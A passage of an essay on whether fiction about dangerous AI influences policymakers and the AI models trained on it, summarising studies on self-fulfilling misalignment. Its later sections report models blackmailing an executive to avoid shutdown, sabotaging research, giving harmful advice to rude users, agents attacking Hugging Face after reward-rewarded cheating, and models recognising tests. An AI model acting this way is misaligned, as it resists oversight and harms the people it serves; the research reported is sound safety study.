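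The link between the film and the order comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. This remark suggests that Biden was already concerned, though people sometimes retell the story as though the film had inspired the order.

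The dates also make it unlikely that the order began with the film. Biden's administration met the heads of leading AI companies in May, the same month the researchers publicly warned about extinction. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Nine days later, when the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies, it said it was already developing an executive order. At most, the film made Biden more eager for an order his staff were already writing.

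Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, so even if the film had been decisive, its influence on policy would have lasted less than fifteen months.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Campaigners have also used fiction to influence officials. Carpenter (2016) points out in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* that scholars often claim popular culture affects international politics but rarely test this by observing the people involved. She interviewed leading figures in the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its main events.

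Carpenter was interested in "constitutive" effects, in which a story changes how people understand an issue, even if it doesn't cause any particular decision. The name "killer robots" is an obvious candidate, because people who hear it may think about a new weapon through characters they already know. Campaigners made the connection to fiction themselves. Carpenter cites two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, one praising the messages in a new *RoboCop* film and the other warning that science fiction might become reality.

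These effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same campaign would have gone without robot films. Carpenter's later survey with Kevin Young found that most Americans who opposed the weapons gave reasons other than films. Officials also did not need the campaign to notice the subject, since the US Defense Department had issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, before the campaign's public launch.

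In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes made to support a ban on autonomous weapons. In the film, tiny drones use facial recognition to identify people and kill them with explosive charges, first in a sales demonstration and then in attacks on politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the technology for such weapons already exists. Campaigners showed the film in Geneva during a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, so it reached some of the diplomats who would have to negotiate a ban.

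Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, disputed the film's plausibility. He argued that governments weren't mass-producing such drones to kill civilians and that people could defend themselves against them. Russell and his colleagues published a reply.

*Slaughterbots* had many of the advantages that *The Terminator* lacks. Its makers understood the technology, made a specific request, and took the film to the right people. Yet by 2025 countries had still not agreed to a ban. The Geneva talks required consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the countries opposed to a binding treaty. Their governments already knew about the danger and had decided against the proposed remedy, so a better film might not have helped.

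### Films that make weapons attractive

An official can also watch a film about a dangerous machine and conclude that the country needs such a machine. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that American defence officials use science fiction as a shared language for discussing military AI, and that this language can encourage an arms race. In his clearest example, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make faster decisions, even bad ones. The question makes it seem dangerous for the United States to have no Terminators if its competitors do.

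Reynolds also thinks such talk draws attention away from the systems that armed forces actually use. American projects such as Maven do not involve humanoid robots, but they influence who dies by processing large amounts of data to help people choose targets. He accepts that invented scenarios can help military planners think more freely.

His quotations show how officials talk, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they bought. Work would have had reason to worry about an enemy that makes faster decisions even without *The Terminator*. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space, may be a better example. Bankston told MEL Magazine that the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle directly inspired it. Critics called the project "Star Wars", and a computer scientist on one of its panels resigned in 1985 because he didn't think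 anyone could trust the software. If Bankston is right, science fiction encouraged Reagan to pursue a doubtful military technology in the same year that another story made him worry about computers.

The evidence about engineers also mostly concerns inspiration. Bankston says that the communicators in *Star Trek* inspired the inventors of the first mobile phone, and that many people, including him, chose their work partly because of science fiction. People can compare a copied gadget with the film it came from, but an engineer who decides not to build something because of a film may leave no record of that decision.

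### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026, some executives and employees of AI companies called for slower development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed that the industry needed to do so. Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to contribute to their own improvement. OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

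None of these reasons comes from a film. The executives may well have grown up watching *The Terminator*, but that doesn't make their later decisions a response to it. The public compared the Hugging Face attack to Skynet after it happened, so the comparison can't explain why OpenAI's agents alarmed the people who investigated them.

### Why WarGames worked

Reagan could order people to answer his question, and it was narrow enough for Vessey's staff to answer within a week. The question went to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official well suited to answer it because he had worked at the NSA and knew how easily people could break into computers. A working group was soon rewriting an old policy, so the answer could go into the new version.

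The asteroid search had similar advantages that didn't depend on the films. A congressional committee asked for a plan, and astronomers already had one with a definite target. Biden also had the authority to act, but Reed says only that he became more worried and doesn't describe him asking a question that his staff had to investigate.

A film about AI would need to leave an official with a similarly practical question, such as "Have any of our AI systems tried to avoid being shut down in tests?", rather than "Will AI kill everyone?", which would start an argument among experts. Officials could put the first question to a laboratory, and researchers already have results to show them. JD Vance's reading of *AI 2027* shows that a story can reach someone with enough authority to ask that question.

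A specific proposal and experts to defend it may not be enough for a film to change policy. *Slaughterbots* reached officials with both, but it failed because powerful governments were opposed. The warning in *WarGames* was easier to act on because nobody in Washington wanted foreign spies to read government files, yet Congress and the White House still fought over who should be in charge of protecting them.

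### The films nobody remembers

All of this evidence comes from cases that people remember because something happened afterwards, which can be misleading. According to the White House log, Reagan watched *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who secretly have criminals killed, on the two nights before he saw *WarGames*. Historians of computer security have no reason to mention those two films. Films seem much less influential if all three are counted than if only *WarGames* is.

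Chris Noessel lists about 120 AI films and television shows. If *WarGames* is the only one that clearly influenced a government, less than 1 per cent of them did. This very rough figure may understate how often warnings in films are acted on, since many of the 120 weren't meant as warnings and some influence goes unrecorded. But Kaplan, who made the case for *WarGames*, also thinks that films rarely influence policy.

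A historian could do better by choosing the films before looking for their effects. A log lists the films Reagan watched, and many of his directives are now public. For every film in the log, the historian could check whether Reagan made a decision on the same subject within two years. Some decisions would follow by coincidence, so the historian would also need to run the same check on similar films that Reagan never watched.

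## Whether stories about dangerous AI affect AI systems trained on them

Companies train AI systems on text that includes novels, film summaries and online arguments about Skynet. If a system learns from that text how machines behave, a story meant to warn people about dangerous AI could make real AI more dangerous. The warning would then help cause the disaster, which is the reverse of Brin's self-preventing prophecy.

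### How a model could learn from fictional machines

Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one word or part of a word at a time. It predicts better if it has learned how different characters behave, for example that a detective talks differently from a pirate. In post-training, developers use examples and scores to make the model answer as a helpful AI assistant. By then it has processed many descriptions of AI systems, and in some of the most famous, the system deceives or kills its makers.

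Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text describing AI systems as dangerous makes models trained on it behave worse. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, urged AI companies to test this hypothesis. His concern also covered nonfiction, since a blog post predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals might do as much harm as a film script.

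A model can apply what it learns about AI to itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident while Anthropic was training Claude 4. The model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts from that research, which recorded an experiment rather than a fictional story, had ended up in its training text.

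Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He was suspicious because AI systems now misbehave in ways that closely match earlier predictions on blogs and in papers. The predictions may have been correct, researchers may find only the kinds of misbehaviour they look for, or the systems may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.

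### Models trained with and without text about AI

To separate these explanations, researchers need models that differ only in what their training text says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained such models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The four main versions used:

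- ordinary web text
- the same text with most material about AI removed
- ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave
- ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that behave well.

The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the text. They imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. Claude had written the questions from texts about AI safety. In one based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose, as Agent-4 does in the story, whether to make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Articles, essays and podcasts were the sources for 2,671 questions, and the invented documents covered the same situations. Another 1,503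 questions came from a textbook. The researchers wrote no documents for these held-out questions, which test whether a model has learned anything more general.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the rates after the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training |
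|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The first two columns support the hypothesis, but unevenly. Removing text about AI improved the models' choices on both sets of questions, and adding good examples helped much more. Adding bad examples had only a small effect on the article questions and none on the held-out ones. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51 per cent doesn't show that the model had learned to favour it.

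One result in the last column runs against the hypothesis. After post-training, the model trained with extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was exposed to a lot of it early, but they didn't test this.

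Timing seems to matter. When the researchers added the bad documents only during the last 9 per cent of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 67 per cent of the time. When they added them only in the final 1 per cent, mixed half and half with other text, it did so over 73 per cent of the time. After post-training, those two models still chose it more often than the ordinary model, at 42 and 43 per cent. The results therefore supported the hypothesis when the bad examples came late, but went against it when they were spread throughout pretraining. Discussions of *2001* and *The Terminator* are presumably scattered throughout a normal model's pretraining, so the result against the hypothesis may be more relevant to old films.

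These small models answered multiple-choice questions, so the scores show which action a model picks from a list, not what it would do with access to a company's email. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance.

Thorough safety training may make the differences much smaller. GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest. But training on examples of well-behaved AI gave no lasting protection. When Tice and colleagues then trained their four models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them, including the one trained on those examples, started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

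### What the filter removed

The filter removed far more than rogue AI stories, so the improvement from 45 to 31 per cent doesn't measure the harm done by those stories. It discarded any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI, "large language models" or an AI safety organisation. It also discarded documents that contained both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "dangerous", even if the two were unrelated. In all it flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining text, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers. One discarded document was a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethics of military AI.

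The researchers made the filter broad on purpose, to test whether text about AI, fictional or not, has an effect. Testing whether fiction matters would require removing fiction alone, and none of the studies described here did that. It wouldn't be very expensive at this scale, since Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000.

The researchers also tested fiction about good AI. One experiment used more than 5,000 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, among them a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Another used nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with a special name. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the documents that directly described how an AI behaves in a dangerous situation.

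Most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot, so a model may learn little about the AI in it, even if that AI is wicked. But the test questions were about choices like the one between obeying people and surviving. HAL faces that choice in the best-known scenes of *2001*, while Huck's companion never does, so a story about a villain may be closer to the test than a story about a friend.

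### The blackmail tests

Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggested that science fiction had made a real product behave badly. Its 2025 paper *Agentic Misalignment* tested AI models by giving them a goal, control of an invented company's email and a threat of replacement. In the best-known test, the model learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

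Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so just as often, and three models from other companies did so in about 80 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and the models generally preferred an ethical option when they had one. Anthropic said it knew of no case of this kind in real use. The percentages therefore don't measure how often models blackmail people outside the experiment.

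Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*, which the company published in May 2026. Safety training might have rewarded bad behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have spread from training in other skills. They favour the third possibility, that safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations with users and so didn't cover a model working by itself with access to email. In that unfamiliar situation, they think, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They suggest that it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. They write that it "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction.

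Researchers gave Claude an opportunity to sabotage cancer research and varied the name the instructions used for it. It behaved much worse when it was called something other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. The researchers conclude that safety training had improved a character called Claude more than it had improved the model's idea of AI systems in general. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the test doesn't show where the model's worse idea of AI systems in general came from.

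They then tried to change the model's expectations by training it on more text. They generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it wants Claude to think and behave. They also generated stories about AI characters who live up to it. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations. Narrators described what the AI was thinking and how it kept calm or set limits. An experimental model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after it was trained on a large set of these documents and stories. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone.

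Fiction helped Anthropic's models but did little for those of Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's stories explained an AI's decisions from its own point of view, and Anthropic's models were presumably much better at applying a story to a new situation. Either difference might account for the different results. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't know which features of the stories mattered, and that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked.

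Good stories might improve Claude's behaviour even if bad stories had never harmed it, so a remedy's success doesn't prove what caused the problem. Another of Anthropic's remedies used no stories about AI. It trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. A small set of these conversations reduced bad behaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. That result fits the idea of a gap in safety training, regardless of what fiction about dangerous AI the model had read.

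The plot of the test doesn't clearly point to science fiction as the source of the behavior either. HAL never threatens to reveal an affair, but human characters in thrillers and soap operas do, and a model continuing a dramatic story could have learned it from them.

News reports made the explanation sound more certain and more specific to fiction than it was. Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. That text would include essays and research papers as well as fiction. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), mentioned only science fiction. The Next Web's article, unlike its headline, said that the explanation was plausible but might be incomplete.

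Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. The results for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less impressive because the company had trained both on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models that hadn't been trained this way.

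### Stories with no AI in them

Models can also pick up habits from human characters. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained finished AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds useful but would do harm.

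After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations. The conversations covered topics that weren't in the stories, so the model wasn't repeating advice from them. In one example, it told a rude user how to bypass a circuit breaker that kept tripping.

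The models even picked up preferences that no character stated. In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they either enjoyed or disliked the work. Researchers then asked the trained model, Kimi K2.6, to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time if the helpers had seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 16 per cent if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43 per cent after neutral stories.

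The model took more from characters who resembled the part it was playing, which the researchers call the affinity effect. They wrote stories in which a helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something, and a dismissive character started talking about crows. In later conversations, the model picked up the helpful character's habit about half the time and the dismissive character's about a tenth of the time. The pattern reversed when the model was instructed to be dismissive.

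The experiments included no machines, so this is speculation, but if the affinity effect also applies to fictional machines, the most frightening ones may not be the worst influence. HAL is courteous and good at its job until it starts killing people, which makes it much closer than Skynet to the polite chatbot character that companies train their models to play.

The results make it harder to blame stories about rogue AI in particular. A company could delete every story about AI and still leave fiction in the training data about helpful people who betray someone after an insult. The results also fit Stuart Russell's argument that models may pick up human aims from human writing, though the researchers planted small, odd habits and didn't test for a wish to survive.

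However, the experiments were quite unlike ordinary pretraining. The stories were short and nearly plotless, each set repeated the same situation thousands of times, and the models were trained on them after the rest of their training was complete. A hundred stories among 6,000 similar ones may have much more influence than the same hundred scattered across the internet.

### Whether writers or developers should change

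If text about dangerous AI does some harm, writers could produce less of it or developers could change how they use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind *AI 2027*, agreed with Turner's claims in the first comment on his post, but wanted it to state prominently that people should still discuss how AI might go wrong and that any intervention should be on the AI systems. Turner at first thought this too defensive, but then added a notice headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". It says that pessimists shouldn't stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among trillions of words of training text.

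Stories about dangerous AI would still exist even if writers stopped producing them now. One commenter on Turner's post argued that warning about misaligned AI could have been a mistake only if a model trained on human writing would be safe had nobody ever written about the subject. Even then, the commenter argued, the chance to train on such writing ended when *2001* came out, and after that people needed to discuss the danger so that developers would know to address it. Another commenter suggested that websites discussing misalignment could try to block the programs that collect training text, so that their writing would still reach people but fewer models.

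Developers can filter out stories and essays about AI villains, or keep them and label them as bad examples. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the harmful text, whereas a model trained on labelled bad examples can learn to recognise unlabelled ones. Developers can also add good examples, as Anthropic did, and the experiments so far favour this approach. Tice and colleagues found that models trained with added good examples made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time. Filtering as well lowered this only to 4 per cent, and after post-training the reduction was only from 9 to 7 per cent. Adding good examples late in pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so a company could improve a model it had mostly trained. Adding them also lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

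Some people are already writing stories to influence how AI models behave. According to Transformer, one organisation received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" that would produce stories about benevolent machines for training models. These stories only have to change a model's behaviour, unlike hopeful fiction written for people.

The strongest argument for restraint by writers is that developers may do nothing about the effect of these stories on AI systems. Turner accepts that if the effect is strong and most companies ignore it, public discussion of AI risk will do some harm. But asking writers to prevent that harm would be hard to defend. IFLScience notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had used their work for training without permission. Authors who never agreed to supply the text have little reason to rewrite it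 for the company's convenience.

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, doubts that the effect is important. It argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's values and that later training matters much more. The attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports this, since OpenAI found that training had rewarded one of the models for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their stories and documents would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

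A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made the more basic objection that, because of instrumental convergence, a sufficiently intelligent system could find reasons to resist shutdown without reading a story. If the writer is right, changing the training text may improve today's systems, which imitate a great deal, but will help less with a system that can plan well for itself.

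Research papers may be riskier training data than fiction, because a paper on catching deceptive models describes the tests, while a film about a deceptive machine gives few practical tips. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 showed that it suspected a test less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Transformer reports that Redwood Research thinks the newer model had probably seen similar tests in training. Alek Westover of Redwood wants developers to filter discussions of security measures out of training data. A misaligned system would then have to work out for itself how to evade those measures, and might make mistakes that people could catch. But a system that has never read about deception would be less useful to researchers who hope to use AI to help make more powerful systems safe.
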